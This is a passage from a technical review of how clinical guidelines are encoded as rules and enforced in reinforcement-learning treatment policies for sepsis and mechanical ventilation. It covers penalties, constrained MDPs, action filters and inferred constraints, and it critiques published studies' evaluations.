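The 2021 edition recommended an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mmHg or higher. The new edition recommends 65 rather than a higher target, adds that a range within about 5 mmHg is reasonable, and suggests 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or over. A rule that encodes the old target as "mean arterial pressure ≥ 65" would now give the wrong answer for some patients.

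| Patient receiving norepinephrine | Rule from the 2021 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, pressure 62 | Too low | Within the reasonable range |
| Aged 72, pressure 62 | Too low | On target |
| Aged 72, pressure 75 | Acceptable | Above the suggested range |

The old rule could harm older patients by pushing a policy to give them more vasopressor than they need. In the panel's analysis of patients aged 65 or over, those with a lower pressure target had an 11% lower relative risk of death. The old rule would also never prompt a lower dose for the 72-year-old with a pressure of 75, because it has no upper limit.

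*Hyperoncotic Albumin (20%) Versus Crystalloids for Mortality in Adults with Sepsis* reports that the panel reversed its 2021 suggestion to use albumin, a blood protein given with fluid. The 2026 edition suggests crystalloids alone but allows albumin for patients who have already received large volumes of fluid or have cirrhosis. A rule that required albumin after a certain volume would now mandate a treatment that the guideline only allows. According to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, the 2026 guidance also sets separate timings for each treatment, whereas the campaign's 2018 bundle had a single one-hour timeline.

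Developers therefore need to store the edition, grade and exceptions with each rule, and review the rules whenever a new edition appears. Even after a rule is updated, the patient records still reflect earlier practice. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so it may contain few older patients whom clinicians deliberately kept at 60 to 65 mmHg, and a policy that follows the new advice could have little support in the data.

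### Encoding guidelines by hand and with language models

Researchers have worked for more than 30 years on computer-interpretable guidelines, which are written in a form that software can execute. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes the main formats. Arden Syntax expresses medical rules, GLIF represents a guideline as a series of steps that hospitals can share, and PROforma and Asbru also represent workflows and timing. These formats let a developer write "within three hours" precisely, but someone still has to decide when the three hours start.

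This manual work is slow, so researchers are now trying to automate it with language models. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of research since 2001, lists 15 studies on extracting recommendations from text and 26 on encoding them.

Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert British cancer guidelines into rules a computer can run. The model listed the medical terms, then the relationships between them, and then wrote 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians judged most of the rules correct. The most common error was omitting a detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also failed to encode the order of events in an instruction to offer a scan before draining the bile duct. This weakness is worrying for intensive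 care, where order and timing matter so much.

The team then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on descriptions of 20 patients. On average, 89% of the program's recommendations were correct, but it missed 23% of those it should have made. Most of these errors came from missing or extra facts about the patient, not from the rules. The program also treats any unrecorded fact as false. If a hospital's record does not mention heart failure, such a program treats the patient as not having it.

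Error rates vary widely with the task. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*, found that the source text supported 266 of 276 extracted rules, or 96.4%. That figure excludes rules the model failed to extract. In 11 thyroid cases, their system misread "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", which put the patient on a higher-risk branch. On a prostate guideline, Kilic and colleagues' system recovered 87.5% of the connections between decisions, but only 69% of the connections it produced were correct.

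Models do worse without a guideline to work from. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write rules for sorting COVID-19 patients by risk. They used 3,277 assessments of 109 patients to compare the models' rules with a set built by experienced clinicians. Average agreement ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. The models were all released before 2026, so newer ones may do better.

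Once the rules exist, ordinary software can apply them more reliably than a small language model can. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, gave both the same guideline knowledge. On one test, the fixed rules reached the correct conclusion in 96% of cases, while the best method in which the language model followed the guideline itself did so in 84%. On another test, the two were almost equal. But when a language model first had to extract the facts from lung cancer records, the fixed rules found the exact cancer stage in only 18% to 32% of cases. The models that read the records had only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

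None of these tests used a sepsis or ventilation guideline. Cancer and radiology rules mostly depend on facts that change slowly, such as a tumour's size, whereas intensive-care rules depend on measurements that change by the minute. Error rates for the rules a treatment policy needs are therefore probably higher than the published ones, and clinicians should check every extracted rule.

### When departing from the guideline is right

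Departing from a guideline can be the right choice. Suppose that one in five patients with septic shock has a good reason not to receive the full 30 millilitres per kilogram. A policy that always gives the full volume complies perfectly but treats a fifth of the patients wrongly. A policy that complies 80% of the time may treat everyone correctly, or it may withhold the full volume from the wrong fifth. The compliance rate alone doesn't show which has happened. Prescott and colleagues warn that conditional recommendations are less likely to suit rigid performance measures or enforcement.

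This argument applies better to clinicians than to learned policies. A clinician who withholds fluids may have heard signs of fluid in the patient's lungs, and can explain the decision. A policy uses only the recorded variables, and it tends to select unusual treatments. Without other evidence, its departure from a guideline is more likely to be a mistake than the same departure by a clinician.

A plausible reason for an exception is not enough to justify it. Many clinicians would hesitate to give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram to someone with heart failure, but Prescott and colleagues cite an analysis of past records in which patients who did not receive that volume within three hours were more likely to die, including those with heart failure or end-stage kidney disease. The result could be due to confounding, but it is still a reason not to treat heart failure as an automatic exception.

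The best candidates for strict enforcement are therefore strong recommendations about treatments that the policy directly controls and that can be checked from the record. A ban on tidal volumes above 10 millilitres per kilogram for patients with diagnosed ARDS nearly qualifies, if the ventilator is in volume-controlled mode and the patient's height has been recorded. The fluid recommendation does not qualify, so it would be better for a program to prompt the clinician for a reason when the volume falls short than to require the full amount.

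## Penalties and limits on average harm

Once a developer has written a guideline as a rule, they can build it into training by subtracting points from the reward whenever a treatment breaks the rule, or by limiting how often the policy may break it on average. With either method, the policy can still choose a forbidden treatment if the treatment's estimated benefit is large enough.

### A penalty sets a price on breaking the rule

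If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and we ignore the discount, each percentage point of estimated survival adds 2 points to a treatment's score. A 30-point penalty therefore cancels a gain of 15 percentage points, and the policy will still recommend a forbidden treatment if its estimated survival exceeds that of the best permitted one by more than that. For example, a forbidden treatment with an estimated survival of 95% scores 90 − 30 = 60, while a permitted one with 75% scores 50.

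This would be a good decision if the 95% were right, but rare treatments often have inflated estimates. In the earlier example, the common treatment saves 80% of patients in a given state, and clinicians gave each of ten rare treatments to six patients. If the rare treatments actually save only 60%, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them looks better than the common one. If all ten break a guideline rule and the developer deducts 30 points from each, a rare treatment with five survivors out of six scores 37 and loses to the common one's 60, but one with six survivors still scores 70 and wins. There is a 38% chance that at least one of the ten has six survivors. The penalty is useful because it prevents more than half of the bad recommendations, but it is still far from a ban.

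Certain survival and certain death differ by 200 points, so a penalty above 200 should outweigh any possible gain from a single violation. Such a penalty may still fail with a neural network, because the network's estimates can exceed the highest possible return, as they did in Kondrup and colleagues' ventilation study. Zhao advises against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because the optimised policy can still violate them if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

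Penalties also add up over a patient's stay, so they can be too strong as well as too weak. After bleeding around the brain, clinicians sometimes use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high. If survival is worth 100 points and each four-hour step of this treatment subtracts 30, seven steps subtract 210. A patient who survives with the treatment then scores −110, below the −100 for a patient who dies without it.

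### Retraining the AI Clinician with penalties

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried this method on the AI Clinician. The team included safety engineers from the University of York and several of the system's original developers. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous decisions, which were giving too little or too much fluid and too little or too much vasopressor. They counted these decisions at 984,269 points in the MIMIC-III records. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

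| Hazard | Definition (pressures in mmHg) | How often clinicians did this in patients at risk | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Mean arterial pressure below 55, no vasopressor, at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) | No clear threshold for low pressure |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95, more than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) | No clear threshold for high pressure, and some patients need it, for example after a brain injury |
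| Too little fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5, no fluid | 356 of 661 (53.9%) | Central venous pressure is a poor guide to fluid needs and has no clear threshold |
| Too much fluid | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres accumulated, more than 240 ml of fluid per hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) | Also relies on central venous pressure |

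Not all of these decisions were mistakes. Patients whose low pressure went untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so clinicians may have tolerated the low pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that the data include some dying patients whom clinicians did not treat for low pressure. A policy that recommended treatment for all these patients would have fewer recorded hazards without necessarily being safer.

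The original AI Clinician already made fewer hazardous choices than clinicians for three of the four hazards. For the third hazard in the table, which could arise in only 661 recorded decisions, the difference was not statistically significant. The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the hazard definitions, and retrained the policy with Q-learning. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error, as the amount "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy". The penalty therefore does not measure how harmful the hazards are, and it is the same for all four.

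| Who chose the treatment | Hazardous choices | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than clinicians, but only 6% fewer than the original policy.

The AI Clinician's grouping of patients may be one reason, if the retrained version kept it. A patient with a pressure of 54 can fall into the same group as one with a pressure of 58, and the policy must then recommend the same treatment for both. The grouping also dilutes the penalty. If only a third of the recorded uses of a treatment in a group met the hazard definition, the average penalty is 10 points, and a gain of 5 percentage points in estimated survival cancels it.

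Festor and colleagues counted hazards in the training data, using the same definitions as for the penalties. The result shows that the penalty reduced the decisions it targeted, but not that the policy became safer in other ways. For example, the retrained policy recommended low vasopressor doses more often, and they suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure. But under the first definition, any dose removes the hazard, even one too small to raise the patient's pressure from 50 mmHg, so the count cannot show whether the doses were large enough to help.

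A stronger test would count hazards that were not used in training. Festor and colleagues name several that a finished system should cover, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure, fluid in the lungs or ARDS. Their four definitions also leave out the sudden jumps in vasopressor dose that Habli and colleagues warned about.

### An estimated survival of 99.75%

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy from the old records. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5, the retrained version 90 and the clinicians 0. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with no discount, so a value of 99.5 means that one in 400 patients with sepsis dies. The clinicians' value of 0 means that half of their patients died.

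Better doses of two drugs could not plausibly reduce deaths from one in two to one in 400. With the AI Clinician's usual discount factor of 0.99, the estimate would be impossible for a typical patient, because certain survival 14 steps away is worth only 87 points. The estimate is more likely wrong, perhaps because of the same bias towards healthy patients that favoured the no-drug policy.

Festor and colleagues conclude that safety constraints need not substantially reduce performance, because the value fell only from 99.5 to 90. That drop is weak evidence if neither value is credible. The two values also use different rewards, since only the second includes penalties. The drop of 9.5 points would mean about one hazardous decision for every three patients if both policies saved the same number of patients, or almost five more deaths per hundred if the retrained policy made no hazardous decisions.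 Reporting survival and violations separately would have avoided this ambiguity.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the harm apart, so that the developer sets a limit on harm instead of choosing a penalty. The problem is to find the policy that

maximises E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ κ

Here t counts the decisions. The cost c could be 1 when the treatment or the patient's condition breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. E is the average over patients and random events, and κ is the limit. A developer can give each rule its own cost and limit.

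The most common way to solve this problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a penalty that the algorithm adjusts during training:

1. Improve the policy using the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Estimate the new policy's expected cost, C.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − κ)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.
4. Repeat until the policy and λ stop changing.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 violations per patient, λ is 30 and η is 100. If the current policy averages 0.12 violations, λ rises by 7 to 37. If the next policy averages 0.03, λ falls by 2 to 35. The procedure searches for the penalty automatically, whereas Festor and colleagues used trial and error.

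The final policy still maximises reward minus a penalty, so it can choose a treatment that breaks the rule if the treatment's estimated reward is inflated enough. The limit caps how often this may happen, provided the algorithm correctly estimates how often the policy will break the rule. The algorithm can usually do this for an action constraint, but for a state constraint it has to predict how the patient will respond.

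Those predictions can be wrong in the same way as estimates of survival. If six patients received a rare treatment and none had a dangerous fall in oxygen, the learner would estimate its risk as zero, even if the true risk is 20%. No value of λ would then discourage the treatment.

The search for λ can also be unstable, because the penalty and the policy each change in response to the other. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, avoid the multiplier by first working out which states and actions keep the policy within a given budget for harm. They tested the method on standard benchmarks and ship navigation, not on patients. According to *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most earlier offline methods cannot handle a strict limit (a small κ), which is what a hospital would want for serious harm.

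### Five patients in every hundred

A limit on average harm caps the total harm but doesn't control how it is distributed among patients. Suppose a hospital allows a policy to cause dangerously low blood pressure in at most 5% of patients. A policy that exposes everyone to a 5% risk meets this limit, and so does one that always harms certain kinds of patient, who make up 5% of the total, and never harms anyone else. If the hospital treats 2,000 patients a year, either policy could harm 100 of them each year without exceeding the limit.

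The optimisation also tends to concentrate the harm, because it uses the permitted violations where each one most increases the estimated reward. When the records contain few examples, the largest estimated gains are often the most inflated, so the five patients may suffer the harm without any real benefit.

If the limit applies to decisions instead of patients, the harm can be even more concentrated. A hundred patients with 18 decisions each have 1,800 decisions, so a 5% limit allows 90 violations. A policy could break the rule at all 18 decisions for five patients, leaving them in danger for the whole 72 hours.

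An average can conceal large differences between patients, as a benchmark based on simulated patients shows. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator from each of several hundred sepsis patients' records and trained policies with the multiplier method. They tested one policy for the whole population on 70 simulated patients whose data they had not used to train it. The patients' lactate stayed below the safety threshold of 4 millimoles per litre for 89% of the time on average, but the standard deviation between patients was 29 percentage points.

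That is close to the largest spread possible, since an average of 89% would give a standard deviation of 31 points if every patient were either always or never below the threshold. About one patient in ten must therefore have spent nearly all the time above it. Most of these patients were probably treatable, at least in the simulator, because policies trained separately for each patient raised the average to 97%. A hospital could not train such a policy for a new patient, because it does not yet know how that patient responds to treatment.

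Wang and colleagues ran a second test on ten simulated patients with low blood pressure. Under the population policy, mean arterial pressure averaged 78 mmHg, within the target range of 65 to 80. But the patients spent only 53% of the time at 65 or above. The average was in range because very high pressures in some patients offset very low ones in others.

Stricter formulations do not allow this averaging. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines a function h(s) that is positive when state s is unsafe, so safety can be defined for each state separately as h(s) ≤ 0. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still limits the expected cost, but to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, the average is zero only if no patient ever has a violation.

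A limit of zero makes sense for a rule about doses, since the policy can always choose a permitted dose. It cannot work for every rule about the patient's condition, because a patient who arrives with a blood pressure of 50 mmHg has already broken a rule that requires at least 65. For such rules, a developer may have to accept a limit above zero on the average cost, but can make the cost of each violation depend on its severity. If every violation has a cost of 1, a pressure of 64 counts the same as a pressure of 35. Zhao warns that limits on expected cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe.

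### A 10% limit on guideline violations

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) uses the multiplier method with rules based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign. Its policies choose among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. A decision counts as a violation if it breaks a rule, for example by giving high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluid or by continuing aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. The limit on violations is an average of 10% of decisions. One version of the policy uses only measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the other also uses clinical notes and how often staff took measurements.

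| Policy | Violations | Estimated value (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Measurements only, no limit | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Measurements only, with limit | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Measurements and notes, no limit | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Measurements and notes, with limit | 5.3% | 0.662 |

Without a limit, both policies broke the rules far more often than clinicians did, even though the team trained them with implicit Q-learning, which stays close to recorded treatment. Conservative learning therefore does not guarantee that a policy follows guidelines. Adding the limit reduced violations by more than half, compared with 6% in Festor and colleagues' study, and hardly lowered the estimated value.

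The 10% limit was higher than the clinicians' violation rate, and both constrained policies ended well below the limit. If the multiplier had settled, it would have dropped to zero or allowed violations to rise towards 10%, so training probably stopped before it did. The good result may therefore be due as much to when training stopped as to the limit.

Even the best rate, 5.3%, amounts to about one violation per patient over 18 decisions. Some of these violations may have been good care, since the current guideline allows clinicians to start fluids and vasopressors together in unstable shock. As in Festor and colleagues' study, the violation rate covers only the rules the team trained the policy to follow.

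### Clinical limits with and without a guardian

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines clinical limits with a limit on leaving the data support. It uses 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Every four hours, the policy sets an exact volume of fluid and an exact vasopressor dose. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, so it rises as organ failure decreases.

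The clinical limits are state constraints that require an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. Fluid can increase urine output, but the policy does not control the ventilator or the oxygen supply.

The limit on leaving the data support is called a guardian. A classifier, ĝ(s, a), gives 0 if a combination of state and treatment lies where records are dense enough, and 1 if it does not. The complete problem is to

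maximise V_reward subject to V_oxygen ≤ κ₁, V_urine ≤ κ₂ and V_ĝ ≤ κ₃

where each V is an expected discounted total under the policy. Like Tumay and colleagues' density penalty, the guardian covers states as well as treatments. But it is itself a limit on an average, so it allows some unfamiliar combinations.

The team trained the policies in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases. They compared versions with and without each safeguard.

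| Policy | Agrees with clinicians | Increases treatment when oxygen or urine output is low | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.32% |
| No clinical limits, no guardian | 0.004% | 2.5% | none |
| Clinical limits only | 0.004% | 49.6% | none |
| Guardian only | 57.1% | 36.9% | 2.32% |
| Clinical limits and guardian | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% |

With clinical limits but no guardian, the policy agreed with clinicians about once in 25,000 decisions. Its fluid volume changed by an average of 49,200 from one step to the next, compared with 648 for clinicians. If the unit is millilitres, as the clinicians' figure suggests, the average change was about 49 litres every four hours. Yan and colleagues could not estimate mortality under this policy because the simulated courses were too unstable.

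Yet they report that the clinical limits reduced the number of unsafe oxygen and urine readings in the simulator even without the guardian. No patient in the records received 49 litres in four hours, so the simulator had to predict the effect from patients who received far less. The policy could therefore improve the simulated readings with doses that would kill a real patient. The clinical limits fail here because they rely on a simulator that has no data on such large doses.

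The guardian also produced most of the final policy's improvement. It reduced estimated mortality from 6.32% to 2.32% on its own, and adding the clinical limits reduced mortality further to 1.38%. Low urine readings fell by 19.0% with the guardian alone and by 19.6% with both safeguards. Low oxygen readings fell by 49.8% with both, so about half remained.

The clinical limits made the policy respond more often when oxygen or urine output was low. Yan and colleagues call these responses appropriate, but their measure counts any increase in treatment. If a patient's oxygen is low because of fluid in the lungs, giving more fluid would lower it further.

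#### What the 78% reduction in mortality rests on

The paper's main result is that estimated mortality was 78% lower than under clinicians. To estimate this, the team started simulations from recorded patients in the test set, let the policy choose treatments, and counted how many simulated patients died before the simulation ended. They used the same type of nearest-neighbour simulator as in training. If the policy had learned to exploit an error in the simulator, the same error would probably recur in the test and make estimated mortality too low.

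The simulator also describes each patient's state with only 13 variables, which include oxygen saturation, urine output, a coma score and age, but not blood pressure or lactate. Clinicians choose vasopressor doses mainly by blood pressure, so omitting it can cause confounding, and the simulator may wrongly predict better survival with less vasopressor.

Yan and colleagues also prove that, given enough records, their policy is safe with high probability. In the proof, "safe" means that average costs stay below their limits, so a safe policy can still cause the concentrated harm described above. The data required grows extremely fast with the number of variables. For 13 state variables and two treatments, halving the distance within which the model compares patients would require about 268 million times as many records to keep the same statistical precision. The proof therefore gives little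 assurance for a database of 18,923 stays.

The paper lists other limitations, including the use of a single hospital, the four-hour time steps and the omission of treatments such as antibiotics. It also notes that clinicians may find the guardian hard to trust because its boundaries come from statistics, not medical reasoning.

### Inferring the limits from clinicians' behaviour

Writing a suitable cost by hand can be hard even for a simple rule. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) assigned a cost of 1 to giving more than 2,000 millilitres of fluid in four hours, and another 1 to giving more than 1 microgram of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. The resulting policy used almost no vasopressors, and its highest dose was 0.0011 micrograms.

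Fang and colleagues point out that this cost is the same for every patient and every dose above the threshold, so 3,000 millilitres incurs the same cost as 2,001. Confounding may also have contributed, because their training method learns from recorded courses of treatment with a low total cost, and many of the patients in those records probably needed little or no vasopressor.

Inverse constrained learning is used to infer the cost from what experts do. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) compares it to inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. Inverse constrained learning searches for the unstated limits that the expert respects. If clinicians avoided a treatment that apparently would have earned more reward, the algorithm infers that the treatment is unsafe.

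Fang and colleagues' version works in four steps:

1. A model learns from hospital records to imitate clinicians and to predict how patients respond.
2. The team asks the model for treatment courses with an unusually high total reward. They assume that such courses break the limits clinicians observe.
3. A second model learns a cost that is high for these generated courses and low for the recorded ones, taking the history of treatment into account.
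4. The policy learns to maximise reward while keeping this inferred cost below a limit.

The method was tested on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III by counting vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and dose changes of more than 0.75 between consecutive steps.

| Source of the treatment | Doses above 0.75 | Changes above 0.75 | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.27% | 2.45% | not reported |
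| Earlier policy without a cost | 7.44% | 21.00% | not reported |
| Hand-written cost | 0% | 0% | 0.0011 |
| Inferred cost | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |

The inferred cost eliminated excessive doses and sudden changes. Fang and colleagues consider its doses more appropriate than those under the hand-written cost. But they describe 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, and a policy that never exceeds 0.11 excludes most of that range, even for patients in severe shock. The table counts only overdoses, and a policy can avoid them all by undertreating the sickest patients.

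To test whether the policy would save lives, the team selected equal numbers of patients who had survived and patients who had died, and ranked them by how closely the clinicians' doses matched the policy's. Among the half with the closest match, 60% had survived, compared with 51% for the earlier policy and 50% expected by chance. This comparison has the same bias towards low doses as the evaluations in which a policy of giving no drugs scored well.

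The inferred cost was also higher for patients who died, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign that it measures the quality of treatment. But the cost also rose with SOFA scores and lactate, so it may largely measure how ill the patients were.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, combine reward and safety in a single Q-value to balance caution against high-reward courses that may include unsafe steps. A policy can therefore still break a rule inferred in this way if the reward is high enough, much as it can when the rule is enforced by a penalty.

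Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method unrealistically treats clinicians' decisions as optimal. In Festor and colleagues' data, clinicians left patients with a mean arterial pressure below 55 untreated more than half the time. Limits learned from such records would permit this, whether the clinicians had good reasons or were too busy. Inferred limits may help developers find precautions that no guideline states, but like the methods that stay close to the data, they preserve clinicians' common mistakes.

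## Blocking forbidden treatments

A penalty discourages a policy from choosing a forbidden treatment but doesn't prevent it. An action filter removes the treatment from the policy's options, so the policy cannot choose it however high its estimated value. A shield predicts how a proposed treatment will affect the patient, and blocks or discourages it if the predicted outcome is unsafe. Developers can add a filter or a shield to almost any policy, but neither ensures that the remaining treatments are good.

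### Filtering after learning and during learning

At each decision, a filter works in three steps:

1. The program lists every treatment the policy could give.
2. It checks each treatment against the rules, using the patient's recorded values, and removes those that break a rule.
3. The policy picks the permitted treatment with the highest Q-value. If the policy gives probabilities instead, the program scales up the remaining ones until they add to 100%.

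For example, if a policy gives three treatments probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the rules forbid the one with 50%, the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

A filter enforces its rule exactly, which a penalty may not. *Learning to Behave* (den Hengst, 2023), a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, compares the two methods on a staffing problem in which the rules forbade some dismissals. On one task, the policy trained with a penalty broke the rules in 0.34% of decisions. The filtered policy never broke them, but it scored lower, at 0.74 against 0.87. On another task, neither policy broke the rules and their scores were almost equal.

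The simplest approach is to train the policy without the filter and add the filter afterwards. But the Q-values are then calculated as if the policy could use forbidden treatments later. Suppose a patient can receive either of two permitted treatments, A and B, and there is no discounting. A leads to a state with a learned value of 90, but that value depends on giving a forbidden treatment there. Without that treatment, the state is worth 40. B leads to a state worth 60 with permitted treatments alone. The filtered policy still chooses A, and the patient ends up in a state worth 40 instead of 60.

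With a filter added afterwards, the policy still picks A, because 90 is more than 60. At the next decision, the filter removes the treatment that gave A its high value, and the patient is left in a state worth 40. Neither decision broke a rule, but under the AI Clinician's reward, the patient's chance of survival is 70% instead of the 80% that B offered.

To avoid this, the developer can also apply the filter in the Q-learning target:

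r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over permitted treatments a′ only

The learner now values A at 40 and B at 60, and picks B. As in batch-constrained Q-learning, an excluded treatment's inflated value can no longer affect earlier decisions.

The filtered target is right only if nobody will give the forbidden treatment later. If clinicians would make an exception in the state that A leads to, A may be worth 90. A developer therefore has to decide whether the Q-values should be based on the treatments the computer may recommend or the ones the patient is likely to receive.

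Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used the simpler kind of filter. They trained 69,120 models on the records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions for COVID-19 in the Netherlands. Every hour, the policy chose a range for the share of oxygen and a range for the pressure left in the lungs after each breath. The filter let the policy move each setting by at most one range at a time, and also restricted when it could recommend stopping ventilation. The team evaluated each trained model with and without the filter, so the Q-values were presumably calculated as if the policy could later make large jumps that the filter would forbid.

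### The guideline-informed ventilation study

Den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested the filter in both places in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*. They built on VentAI, a ventilation policy without guideline rules, described in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*. VentAI's estimated value was 83.3, versus 51.1 for clinicians. It already chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 millilitres per kilogram about three times as often as clinicians did.

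According to the thesis, the team used 10,581 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III, with 165,275 decisions at four-hour intervals, and sorted patients into 650 groups. They divided tidal volume, oxygen share and the pressure left after each breath into seven ranges each, which gives 343 combinations.

The rules came from the trial of smaller breaths mentioned earlier. Its patients had ARDS, but clinicians have since extended its strategy to other ventilated patients. The trial started at 6 millilitres per kilogram, but after consulting clinicians, the team set the limit at 8.5. They also encoded the trial's table of matching oxygen and pressure settings. For example, 50% to 70% oxygen requires a pressure of 8 to 10 cmH₂O, and pure oxygen requires 18 to 24. These rules permit the same 72 of the 343 combinations for every patient.

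The policies always complied when the filter was part of the learning target. Policies filtered afterwards complied more often than clinicians, but not always. A policy that always picks the highest Q-value gives one treatment a probability of 100%, so if the filter removes that treatment, no probability is left to rescale. The program then imitated clinicians without a filter, which could reintroduce a forbidden treatment. Choosing the permitted treatment with the highest Q-value would have prevented this, but the Q-values would still have included expected rewards from forbidden treatments later.

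The estimated rewards follow the order that the example of A and B suggests. The team estimated them with fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the value of a finished policy from the records. Among policies that always pick the highest Q-value, the unfiltered one scored slightly higher than the one with the filter in the target, which scored significantly higher than the one filtered afterwards. All three scored higher than the clinicians.

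The small loss in estimated reward is weak evidence that the rules barely worsen patient outcomes. The effective sample size, the number of recorded patients who effectively contribute to an estimate, was zero or nearly zero for all three policies. Almost no patient had received the sequence of settings that these policies would have chosen, so the scores depend on the learned evaluation model. Policies that spread their choices over several treatments had larger effective sample sizes. With recorded outcomes weighted by how well the treatment matched the policy, the versions of these policies that followed the guideline did about as well as clinicians.

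#### Small breaths and missing pressures

The percentages below come from the thesis's counts of the settings that clinicians and policies chose for 28,261 decisions in the test data.

| Share of decisions | Clinicians | Unfiltered policy | Filter during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume in the three highest ranges (forbidden) | 18.7% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Oxygen and pressure in a permitted combination | 66.4% | 71.1% | 100% |
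| Tidal volume in the two lowest ranges | 1.6% | 18.5% | 14.2% |
| Pressure in the three highest ranges | 3.6% | 5.9% | 0% |

Den Hengst concludes that the compliant policy avoids extreme settings. It avoids very large breaths but not very small ones, because the rule sets an upper limit on tidal volume but no lower limit. The policy chose the lowest range of tidal volumes 512 times, while clinicians chose it only twice, so there was hardly any data on it. If the study kept VentAI's ranges, this range and the next one up are both below 5 millilitres per kilogram. Some patients need breaths that small, but the policy chose these two ranges about nine times as often as clinicians did.

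The filter also seems to have removed settings that the guideline requires. The compliant policy used four ranges of tidal volume and 18 combinations of oxygen and pressure. Since 4 × 18 is 72, the number of permitted options, these must be all of them, and none includes the three highest pressure ranges. Yet the trial's table calls for high pressures when a patient needs nearly pure oxygen. The filter probably removed these pressures because the highest oxygen range was too wide to separate these patients from others who need less pressure. A policy can therefore comply with the encoded rules in every decision and still be unable to follow the guideline for the sickest patients.

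The tidal volume limit has a similar problem. One of VentAI's ranges ran from 7.5 to 10, so if the team kept that range, the filter permitted volumes above its own limit of 8.5. The filtered policy chose the highest permitted range in 39% of decisions.

#### No benefit from reward shaping

A filter cannot enforce the guideline's targets for the patient's condition, because they are state constraints. The team therefore added a reward for progress towards four targets: a plateau pressure of at most 30 cmH₂O, a blood pH between 7.2 and 7.5, at most 35 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation of at least 88%. As in *medR*, each step earned γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but here Φ is the share of targets met, multiplied by a weight c.

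This reward shaping did not improve the estimated reward at any weight, and the highest weight, 6, made it much worse. Patients in the records already met 97.8% of the targets on average, so the extra reward did little to distinguish good treatment from bad.

According to the thesis, the sharp drop occurred because 20 steps at a weight of 6 could earn 120 points, more than the 100 for survival. This doesn't fit the formula, because what a patient gains by entering a good state is subtracted at the next step. The discounted total depends only on the patient's starting condition and lies between −6 and 0, so shaping of this kind should leave the best policy unchanged. The drop may instead come from how the team implemented the reward or from learning that had not converged.

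### A shield that predicts blood glucose

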